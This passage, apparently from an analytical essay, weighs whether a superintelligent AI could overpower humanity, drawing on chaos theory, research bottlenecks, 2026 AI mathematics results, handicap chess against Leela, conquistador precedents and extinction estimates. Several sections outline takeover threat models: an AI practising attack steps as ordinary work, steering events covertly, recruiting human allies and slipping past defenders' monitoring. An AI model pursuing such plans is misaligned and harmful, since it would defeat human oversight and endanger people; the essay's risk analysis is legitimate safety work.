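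Each system that stayed out of the attack would deprive the attackers of its labour, and the defenders might gain it. This is why it matters to compare AI with people who have AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Karnofsky argues that a balance among many companies and governments with their own AI would not help if the AIs shared goals that differ from ours and were willing to coordinate. He is right, but his conclusion depends on that assumption. If most systems did what their users asked, people attacked by 1.6 million copies of one model could call on several times as many copies of others.

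### Knowledge that nobody has written down

An AI that had read everything on the internet would still lack some of what Bob inherited. Grace points out that people also learn by copying habits, by working alongside others, and from objects that embody knowledge. A factory's owner benefits from the thought that went into building it, even if nobody could write that thought down. Engineers in chip factories rely on a good deal of knowledge like this. Grace expects that AI systems could learn from the same sources if people gave them the same opportunities, which would mean putting them to work in factories, offices and laboratories.

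*Limits to Learning* goes further, arguing that an AI would have to learn to take over the world by trying, and that its early failures would be conspicuous. The AI would have no precedent to imitate, and it couldn't practice in an exact simulation of the world, because nobody can build one. The Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience in days because it could play against itself as often as needed, and every game gave it reliable new data. This was possible because people designed the rules of Go, so a computer can simulate the game exactly.

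The essay probably underestimates how much experience a first attempt can draw on. The leader of a successful coup has usually never led one before, but has read about others and commanded soldiers. An AI could similarly practise the parts of a takeover separately, many of which would look like ordinary work. A system that tests a bank's computers for weaknesses, negotiates contracts and manages a warehouse is gaining relevant experience with its employer's approval. The essay's argument is stronger for steps that have no everyday counterpart, such as the first use of a new kind of weapon.

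Copies might also gather unwritten knowledge faster than people can. A surgeon with thirty years of experience can pass on only part of what they know, and each student needs years to absorb it. Epoch AI notes that if millions of digital workers learned from their work and shared the results, AI systems could accumulate knowledge much more quickly than humans do, and would then have a culture of their own as well as ours. Their learning speed would still depend on how long real-world results take to arrive. A thousand copies can run a thousand experiments at once, but if a cell culture needs two weeks to grow, they all have to wait two weeks.

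## What more intelligence can and cannot achieve

Tasks differ in headroom, which is how much better than the best human it is possible to do them. Greater intelligence can't make a cell culture grow faster, but a better mathematician might find in a day a proof that others have sought for a century. AI can be far ahead of people only at tasks with a lot of headroom. Grace guesses that the tasks that would matter in a contest with humanity have a lot, but thinks this isn't obvious.

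### Tasks with a low ceiling

Headroom can be small because people already come close to the best possible result. A careful player can always force a draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine can beat that player. Headroom can also be small because people have already gained most of the value. Grace gives the example of forks, which designers still improve. If today's forks are 95 per cent as good as a fork can be, a designer of unlimited genius could make them only about 5 per cent better. Other tasks are so hard that each further improvement soon takes far more effort than the one before. Grace doubts, for example, that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

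She expects a lot of room to improve on human performance where people use clumsy methods. For example, humans can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. Another example is macroeconomics, which she seems to think about using her intuitions about water. She also expects a lot of room for improvement in work limited by how fast someone can think, and in contests such as chess, where a player gains from any improvement that the opponent can't match.

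Grace describes what the world might look like if there is little room to improve on human performance. Advertisements become more persuasive, but people soon get better at resisting them. Brilliant virtual prosecutors face equally brilliant virtual defence lawyers. Science has a short golden age, but progress is extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and medicine is not one of them. Some of this depends on both sides having the same AI. A brilliant virtual prosecutor would do much better against an ordinary human lawyer, and an attempted takeover could be just as one-sided.

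### Chaos and the limits of prediction

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and could calculate the entire future. Researchers at AI Impacts have used chaos theory to argue that no real mind could come close, however intelligent. In a chaotic system, a small error in what someone knows about the present grows exponentially:

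δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the error at the start, δ(t) is the error after time t, and λ is the rate of growth. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, it lasts for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

To extend the forecast by a time τ, the forecaster has to divide the starting error by e^(λτ). Each further extension of the same length requires dividing by the same factor again, so the precision needed soon becomes impossible to achieve.

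*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how quickly small errors grow on a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, that stand L = 5 cm apart. If the ball is slightly off its intended line, it strikes the curved disk at a slightly different angle and leaves in a slightly different direction. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R = 5. The forecast fails when the error is as large as a disk's radius, because the ball may then miss the disk.

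| Error at the start | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | about 3 |
| 1 micrometre | about 6 |
| 10 nanometres | about 9 |
| 0.1 nanometres (the width of an atom) | about 12 |

Each hundredfold gain in precision lets a player predict only about three more bounces of the ball. Quantum mechanics prevents any player from predicting many more, since measuring the ball's position more finely than an atom's width makes its speed less certain. A superintelligence with excellent cameras might predict eight bounces, more than people can, but not twenty.

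This would block some plans. An AI could not predict two months ahead that a storm will close a particular airport on a particular morning, so it could not schedule an attack to coincide with the closure. It may also be unable to predict what one minister will say in a meeting next year. Single neurons can behave chaotically, although nobody knows how much this affects what a whole person does.

Many other plans would still work. An attacker could prepare for any weather, or wait until the forecast showed a storm three days away. AI Impacts also notes that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. Suppose an AI sends a fraudulent email to a thousand employees, each of whom has a 1 per cent chance of opening the attachment. The AI can't predict who will open it, but the chance that at least one person will is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99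 per cent.

The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos ruled out effective planning, it would rule out human planning too, since humans live in the same chaotic world. To show that AI could not plan much better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world that a planner can use. The essay argues that there is no principled reason to believe this. That is a fair answer to the claim that chaos makes superintelligence harmless, but showing that AI could do much better than people at a particular task requires evidence from that task.

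### Does science wait for thought or for experiments?

Many scientists would say that their work is slow because experiments are slow. In 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed that we think about intelligence as economists think about labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a field that has run out of data may gain little from more intelligence. He lists five things that could limit what very intelligent AI achieves:

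1. **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between them.
3. **Complexity.** Even very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
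4. **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down even technologies that work.
5. **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some energy.

Amodei wrote this list for an essay about the good that AI could do, and the list applies differently to a hostile AI. A system that wanted to harm people would not wait for a clinical trial to show that its product was safe. But it would have to hide its work, which would slow its research because it couldn't openly order equipment or ask many laboratories for help.

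In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that waiting sets some limit. They describe a three-hour shopping trip in which two hours go on riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, and no vehicle could cut it below the hour spent in the shop. The same reasoning gives a formula for research:

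speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

w is the share of the time that goes on waiting for the world, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If a project spends 30 per cent of its time waiting, thinking a hundred times faster makes the whole project only about 3.3 times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this underestimates AI because w is not fixed. A better reasoner may realise that existing observations already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test that is nearly as reliable. It can run many crude tests at once, or design a device that will work whichever of its ten best guesses is right. If a project needs twenty two-week experiments, one after another, the waiting adds up to forty weeks, but someone who could reach the same result in five experiments would wait only ten weeks.

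Their historical examples support this to different degrees. Albert Einstein completed his general theory of relativity in 1915. Its famous test had to wait for the eclipse of 1919, but careful physicists could have accepted the theory without it, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not. Engineers use very little trial and error on space probes because mistakes are so expensive, and they spend the time getting the design right instead. But both examples come from fields where a few precise laws cover almost everything. Biology has no such laws for predicting which molecule on a cell a given virus will attach to. That depends on what evolution happened to produce, so researchers have to find out by observation.

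The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. This shows that clever people can remove a bottleneck, but the project still took thirteen years. Faster thinkers might have found the improvements sooner, but how much sooner depends on how many of them needed laboratory testing.

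Running many crude tests in parallel can make up for their inaccuracy, but only if the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If a quick test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 25 independent tests is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a drug is harmless to mouse cells and poisonous to people, 25 tests on mouse cells will all give the same wrong answer.

Amodei's conclusion about biology is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's than his list suggests. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. For much of that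 time, the main obstacle was apparently the lack of an idea rather than a lack of data. Amodei also expects AI to loosen the limits by inventing new ways to experiment, such as testing on cells instead of live animals.

### What happened in mathematics

AI should now be able to go well beyond people in fields where thinking is the only bottleneck. Mathematics is the clearest case because it requires no laboratory, and in 2026 AI went well beyond human mathematicians.

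OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes hundreds of new results from an internal model, which the company released on 6 October. Most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson counts 372 major results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The conjecture implies that for many such problems, improving even slightly on the standard method computers use to find approximate answers is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

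Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages in which she writes that the AI's proof rests on a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists. The AI used an approach that the specialists had not, which is what one would expect if their approaches covered only a small part of what is possible.

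Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture, posed in 1991, is roughly that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. Human mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, which also settled two other central problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture.

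On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after several independent programs had checked it.

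Alpöge's proof took months of expert guidance, unlike most of the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects early reactions, including a number theorist's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. So the proof is partly the achievement of a human working with AI, the combination that Narayanan and Kapoor think we should compare with AI alone. The October results are better evidence about AI by itself. Grace's imaginary mathematicians in section 2 could all solve problems of difficulty nine but not ten. Similarly, in October an AI given one prompt solved problems that whole fields had failed to solve.

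These results surprised well-informed people. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. People can be wrong about when a problem will be solved without being wrong about how much headroom a task has. But these forecasts are still a reason for caution about assuming that humans are near the ceiling in some other field.

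Some of the new theorems limit what more intelligence can achieve. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, called matrices, takes about n³ steps by the method taught in schools. People had brought this down to about n^2.373, and OpenAI's October method needs n^2.25. In a November post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) discusses a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Ignoring constant factors, which can matter a great deal in practice, the best possible method is only about five and a half times faster than the best human one for tables with a million rows. A similar proof limits how fast anyone can compute the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout engineering. For a billion data points, the number of steps falls by about the same factor. The methods people had found were already fairly close to the fastest possible, even though people were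 far from finding the best proofs.

Other supposed limits turned out not to exist. OpenAI also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held belief that the work needed to solve certain logical puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Hundreds of papers had relied on it to argue that various computing tasks were hard. Turning the result into useful programs will take more research, but it shows that a widely accepted limit on intelligence can be wrong if no one has proved it.

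### From proofs to laboratories

Mathematics may be unusually well suited to AI. Its problems have exact statements, and a program such as Lean can check an attempted proof with little computation and without waiting for anything outside the computer. An AI can therefore fail thousands of times and learn from each failure. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", but Williams points out that the ability to prove it may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

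Mathematical ability leads to power most directly through codebreaking, which doesn't require growing cells or building a factory. Banks and armies protect their secrets with codes that rely on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. Aaronson expects some of the new algorithms to break codes now in use. He is almost certain that AI companies are already holding back at least one major result of this kind, although he is much less confident about what it is.

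Evidence from biology is less dramatic. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents could choose the next experiment, the skill Yudkowsky and Soares's reply depends on. The researchers took twenty decisions from the records of real drug and genomics laboratories. They gave each agent the evidence available at the time, hid what the laboratory did next, and marked the agent's choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

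GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent, while the weakest of the five agents met 18.4 per cent. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next experiment. When the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so they had apparently failed to see which part of it mattered.

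The test has two weaknesses as evidence of how far AI could surpass human experts. Reilly and colleagues based the criteria on what each laboratory actually decided, so an agent that thought of a better experiment would have lost marks for it. They also made tasks harder when an AI passed them too easily. The scores show that these agents often disagreed with experts, which probably means they were worse, but the test could not have identified an agent that was better. OpenAI's October proofs also came from an unreleased model, so the gap between the results in mathematics and biology may be partly due to differences between the models.

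Ordinary laboratory work is also messier than the data in scientific papers. It includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and contradictory observations. A surprising result may also come from a dirty test tube, a problem that doesn't arise in mathematics. Existing tests tend to use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026.

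AI can sometimes make discoveries by reading biological data. In September, Anthropic announced that AI agents in its biology laboratory had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the announcement caused controversy. Better thinking could help find such patterns, since noticing one in a sequence already on file requires no new experiment. Learning what the pattern does in a living cell still takes laboratory work.

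Robots are taking over some laboratory work. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) describes a visit to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where AI-run robots have replaced laboratory benches and a model writes entries in the lab notebook. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes machines that run experiments day and night on subjects from batteries to cancer therapies. A laboratory that never closes has 168 working hours a week instead of 40, about four times as many. But each culture still takes as long to grow, and people still repair the robots.

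Engineering probably relies on physical experiments more than mathematics does and less than biology does. A chip designer can test most ideas in simulation, because the physics is well understood, but a new manufacturing process may need months of trial runs. AI should therefore have a larger advantage in designing machines from familiar parts than in inventing new materials.

Strategy is the field where it is hardest to judge what more intelligence could achieve. No program can check a strategy the way Lean checks a proof, and a general or a politician can rarely try the same plan twice. LabBench may be closer to strategy than any mathematical test is, since both require deciding what matters in incomplete evidence. But a strategist only has to be better than the opponent, and nothing suggests that human generals and politicians are close to the best possible.

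### Steering without forecasting

A plan to defeat humanity might not need the long-range forecasts that chaos makes unreliable. It could instead rely on steering events towards a goal and correcting course when they go wrong, which requires accurate predictions only as far as the next correction.

A pinball player who could nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended line after every bounce could keep it in play indefinitely, even though nobody could have predicted its path from the start. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disk, and the player would then correct it again. Heninger observes that professional players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on the flippers, send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it, and repeat. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which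 is one rod hanging from another. It normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright without anyone having to predict its swings.

An AI that wanted power could work in the same way. It could keep moving its money without knowing which company would be the most valuable in ten years, and deal with an official's replacement without having predicted the resignation. The limits Amodei describes on data and experiments would matter less if the AI could rely on existing technology, because they matter most for plans that need a new invention, such as an unfamiliar weapon.

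Steering works only if the AI can see what has gone wrong and gets another chance. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success. If one failure ends the plan, it succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. If the AI can retry each failed step once, at the same odds, the plan succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A plot that people would shut down at its first visible mistake doesn't allow such retries, so an AI that has to act in secret benefits less from steering than a company or government working openly.

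Human defenders who watch their systems closely can undo an intruder's changes before the effects build up, even if the intruder is smarter than they are. They can also make themselves harder to predict, for instance by choosing at random which machines to inspect each day. An attacker could be much better at planning and still lose to defenders who notice problems sooner and control more of the machines.

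## How far skill makes up for a weaker position

A newly built AI would start with no army, factories or money, and it would run on computers that people could unplug. To overpower humanity, it would have to make up for this with skill. Chess offers a way to measure how large a disadvantage skill can overcome, because a strong player can give a weak one "odds" by starting without some pieces.

### An amateur against Stockfish

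The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, played handicap games against Stockfish 14, a program far stronger than any human. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, titotal's rating is about 1,100. A master has about 2,200, the top player Magnus Carlsen had 2,853, and Stockfish 14 has an estimated 3,549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula from section 2 gives titotal an expected score of

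E = 1 / (1 + 10^((3,549 − 1,100)/400)) ≈ 1 / 1,300,000

That is about one point in 1.3 million games, and titotal thinks the true figure is even lower. The results were very different when Stockfish played with some of its pieces missing.

| Stockfish plays without | titotal's lead in material | Games | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rook | 14% | about 50 | about 2% |
| two bishops | 18% | 4 | about 50% |
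| its queen | 30% | 10 | about 90% |

The lead in material is based on the traditional piece values: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. We can also use the Elo formula to convert a score into a rating difference. A player who scores 90 per cent performs about 380 points above the opponent, so the extra queen let a player rated 1,100 perform at about 3,900.

titotal won by avoiding large blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Without its queen, Stockfish starts with 30 points of material against 39. If the players exchange all their knights and bishops, it has 18 against 27, so the human's lead grows from 30 to 50 per cent and the program has fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late. By then Stockfish had often won back most of the deficit.

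titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of the fight hardly matter because the amateur can't expect to win. titotal replies that the same reasoning would make Stockfish certain to beat an amateur without its queen, and it isn't. At some level of disadvantage a task becomes too hard, however intelligent the player. A less intelligent AI that people control might therefore defeat a more intelligent one that they don't.

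titotal does not claim that a 30 per cent lead in resources would protect humanity, since generals have often won when heavily outnumbered. Four games also say little about the value of two bishops. But nine wins in ten without the queen is a clear result against this particular program.

### A program trained to play from behind

Other programs do much better with missing pieces. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program usually called Leela, first adapted it for handicap play with a setting called "contempt", which makes it treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives an early version a rating of only about 1,800 when playing without its queen in fairly quick games on the website Lichess. The volunteers then trained separate neural networks for particular handicaps, and *One million games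 by LeelaOddsBots* reports that these are much stronger than contempt alone.

In May 2025 a version of Leela trained to play without a knight beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14–2 in sixteen games of blitz (fast chess), according to McShane (2025) in *Man and machine*. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the Leela programs, reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost thirteen. Other players in the world's top fifty had done worse, scoring 4 per cent in eighty games without a win. Nakamura expected the handicap to matter more when Leela played without a rook, but he lost that match too, by 9.5 to 4.5, as Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

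In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead against a version of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that starts without its queen, while its opponent starts without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the two speeds allowed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won more games than he lost, scoring 20–14.

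The human had only a few minutes in all these games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, published in December 2025, describes a slower test. Nineteen strong players at a chess club each had ninety minutes per game, plus thirty seconds a move. The organisers paid prize money for wins and draws, and ruled out cheating. Leela played at blitz speed on Kaufman's home computers, one of which ran up to twelve games at once.

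Leela played 31 of the games without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. That is a performance rating of 2,321, slightly above the standard for a FIDE Master. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with an accuracy above 90 per cent. Leela usually kept the position complicated and reduced its deficit gradually, until one serious error by the human made the game close.

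The slower games also show how much extra thinking time helps. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that strong humans with an extra rook play about 600 rating points better in ninety-minute games than in three-minute ones. In slow games, Leela would be an even match for a player rated about 2,600 if it started without a knight, and about 2,400 if it started without a rook. The extra time helped the humans about three times as much as having Leela give up a rook instead of a knight. Human defenders could likewise do much better in a fight that gives them weeks to respond than in one that gives them minutes.

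### Why Stockfish does badly without a queen

The chess engine Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. This works well between equals but hurts a side that is already losing. Suppose one move loses slowly whatever the opponent does. Another loses at once to a single good reply, but wins if the opponent misses it, as an amateur would six times in ten. Stockfish picks the first move and loses, whereas a player who knew the opponent's weaknesses would pick the second and win more often than not.

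Leela's handicap versions choose moves more like that player does. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman explains that they try to maximise the chance of a win or draw against a human of about the level the handicap implies. They also avoid even exchanges because, as Kaufman points out, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. titotal's method depended on a program that allowed those exchanges.

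In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured how much expecting perfect replies hurts a chess program's play. A program like Leela examines thousands of possible continuations before it moves. The longer an ordinary search runs, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. Joshi's version stops this shift after it has examined a position a set number of times. It then keeps sampling the opponent's replies in the same proportions, including mistakes that looked attractive at first, while still improving its own moves. Joshi tested both methods against the same opponent, with the program playing without its queen.

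| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more thinking eventually made the program worse, because it was preparing for an opponent who didn't exist.

titotal's result with the queen is therefore mostly a fact about Stockfish. By December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero, a human needed to be close to the strength of an international master, around 2,400, just to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. That is well over 1,000 points above titotal. A slow game would help an amateur, but probably not enough to win nine times in ten.

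Some handicaps are still too large for skill to overcome. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess describes losing repeatedly to Leela when it lacked only its queen. The reader then played Leela without both its bishops and both its knights, and beat it after about nine games. The piece values in Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put that handicap at 13 points, compared with 9 for a queen. Leela had so few pieces left, and so few possible moves, that the reader could check each move for danger.

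Online records probably make Leela look somewhat stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder version, and that many play as fast as Leela even though they could take more time. These objections apply less to the Jerusalem games, though only 31 of those were played with a missing rook.

### What chess leaves out

In chess, both sides see the whole board, the rules never change and nobody can invent a new piece. titotal thinks the secrets, inventions and betrayals of the real world all favour the more intelligent side. Inventions probably do, if the AI has somewhere to build them. Secrecy can help either side, since an AI can hide its plans and its overseers can hide which of its actions they are checking.

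Leela also had far more practice than an AI planning a takeover could have. Its developers trained it for handicap play, and it has now played more than a million handicap games against people. An AI that had never fought from a weak position might make Stockfish's mistake and overestimate its opponents. But practice at one handicap can carry over to another. The version that gave up its queen for a knight used a network trained for a missing rook. An AI's practice in ordinary work, described in section 2, might similarly carry over to a real conflict.

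The organisers of these games banned people from using chess programs, but human defenders would use whatever AI they trusted. A Jerusalem player who could have checked each move with Stockfish would have avoided most of the errors that Leela's wins depended on. The advising program could be worse than Leela at handicap chess, as long as it recognised blunders and was on the human's side.

The size of the handicap is the hardest part of the chess comparison to apply to a conflict between AI and humanity. A missing queen leaves Leela with 77 per cent of its opponent's material, but an AI that people discovered early might have only a tiny fraction of humanity's resources. titotal writes that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". On the other hand, an AI could persuade some people to change sides, which Leela cannot do with its opponent's pieces.

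### Small forces that conquered large societies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region without an overwhelming advantage. He draws on three cases from the early sixteenth century, though he says he isn't a historian.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés entered its capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until an uprising forced the Spaniards to flee with heavy losses. The city of Tlaxcala sheltered them, and Cortés organised a general revolt against the Aztecs. By the final assault in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies.

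Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and gave orders through him for months. He later killed the emperor and allied with some Inca generals, although Spain did not secure control until 1572. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

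Disease is the most obvious objection. Smallpox swept through Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers pressed this point, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the qualification after reading three long histories.

Afonso de Albuquerque's success suggests that a small force can win without help from disease, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. But he wanted only ports, while Cortés and Pizarro took whole empires, and he had excellent ships and more support from home than they did. His success therefore doesn't show that Cortés could have conquered Mexico with 500 men if its people had been healthy.

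Technology mattered too, but Kokotajlo thinks it can't fully explain the Spaniards' success. They had steel, horses and gunpowder, but their guns took about two minutes to reload. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he adds that many of them swapped metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of this kind of conquest and the people they attacked had none.

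Local allies may explain more than either. In his talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. Replies to the talk add that the Spaniards left much of the local power structure in place for years, and that many of the peoples of Mexico were already enemies and looked for allies against each other. Tlaxcala, for example, had its own reasons to fight the Aztecs.

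By the final battle, Cortés had far more than 500 men. His coalition was roughly as large as the Aztec army, which had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. His achievement was building that coalition and ending up in charge of it, though he later betrayed his allies. An AI might similarly need human helpers more than better weapons. Its chances would then depend heavily on how divided people were and whether any of them saw it as a useful ally.

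We can't infer from three successes how often such attempts succeed. When a listener asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo recalled perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He did not know how many had failed elsewhere. Cortés himself was nearly destroyed and survived partly because he could retreat to Tlaxcala, whereas an AI whose overseers controlled all its computers would have nowhere to retreat to.

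### Estimates from past cases

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one in question, and count how often the outcome occurred. Freitas-Groff applies this method to superhuman AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He gives most weight to the arrival of a new species much more intelligent than those before it.

About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans reached their part of the world. If humans are the only relevant example, the estimated chance of extinction is 50 per cent. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that they caused. Averaging over all eight species of great ape gives about 6 per cent, and averaging over some 450 species of primate gives about 0.1 per cent. The estimate changes by a factor of 450 depending on which animals count as similar to superhuman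 AI.

Another class consists of inventions that seemed threatening when they appeared. None of them killed everyone, but a short record of survival doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical starting assumption, called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After n inventions and no extinctions, it gives the next invention a chance of

P(extinction) = 0.5 / (n + 1)

With twenty earlier inventions, the chance would be about 2.4 per cent. His own lists give between 0.6 and 6 per cent, depending on what he counts as a threatening invention. These estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption, because nobody has ever observed a human extinction. Known threats such as asteroids and engineered diseases form a third class, averaging only about 0.005 per cent over fifty years.

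Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined. He presents these figures as a starting point and encourages readers to adjust them. He also estimates that AI would control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources now available to humans, based partly on figures such as the share of the economy that governments spend. This second range is not a probability of takeover, because AI could control a large share of resources without people losing the ability to take them back.

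Like the forecasts in section 1, the extinction figures combine "could" with "would". Humans could wipe out many species they leave alone or protect, and those species count as survivors in Freitas-Groff's data. The chance that AI becomes able to cause human extinction may therefore be far higher than his figures.

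## Whether any means would kill every human

Freitas-Groff's estimates do not depend on how an AI would kill everyone. In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, considered the possible means. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length from the report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

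### A hypothesis to disprove

The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. They then tried to disprove their hypothesis by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, three threats that people often regard as existential. They did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

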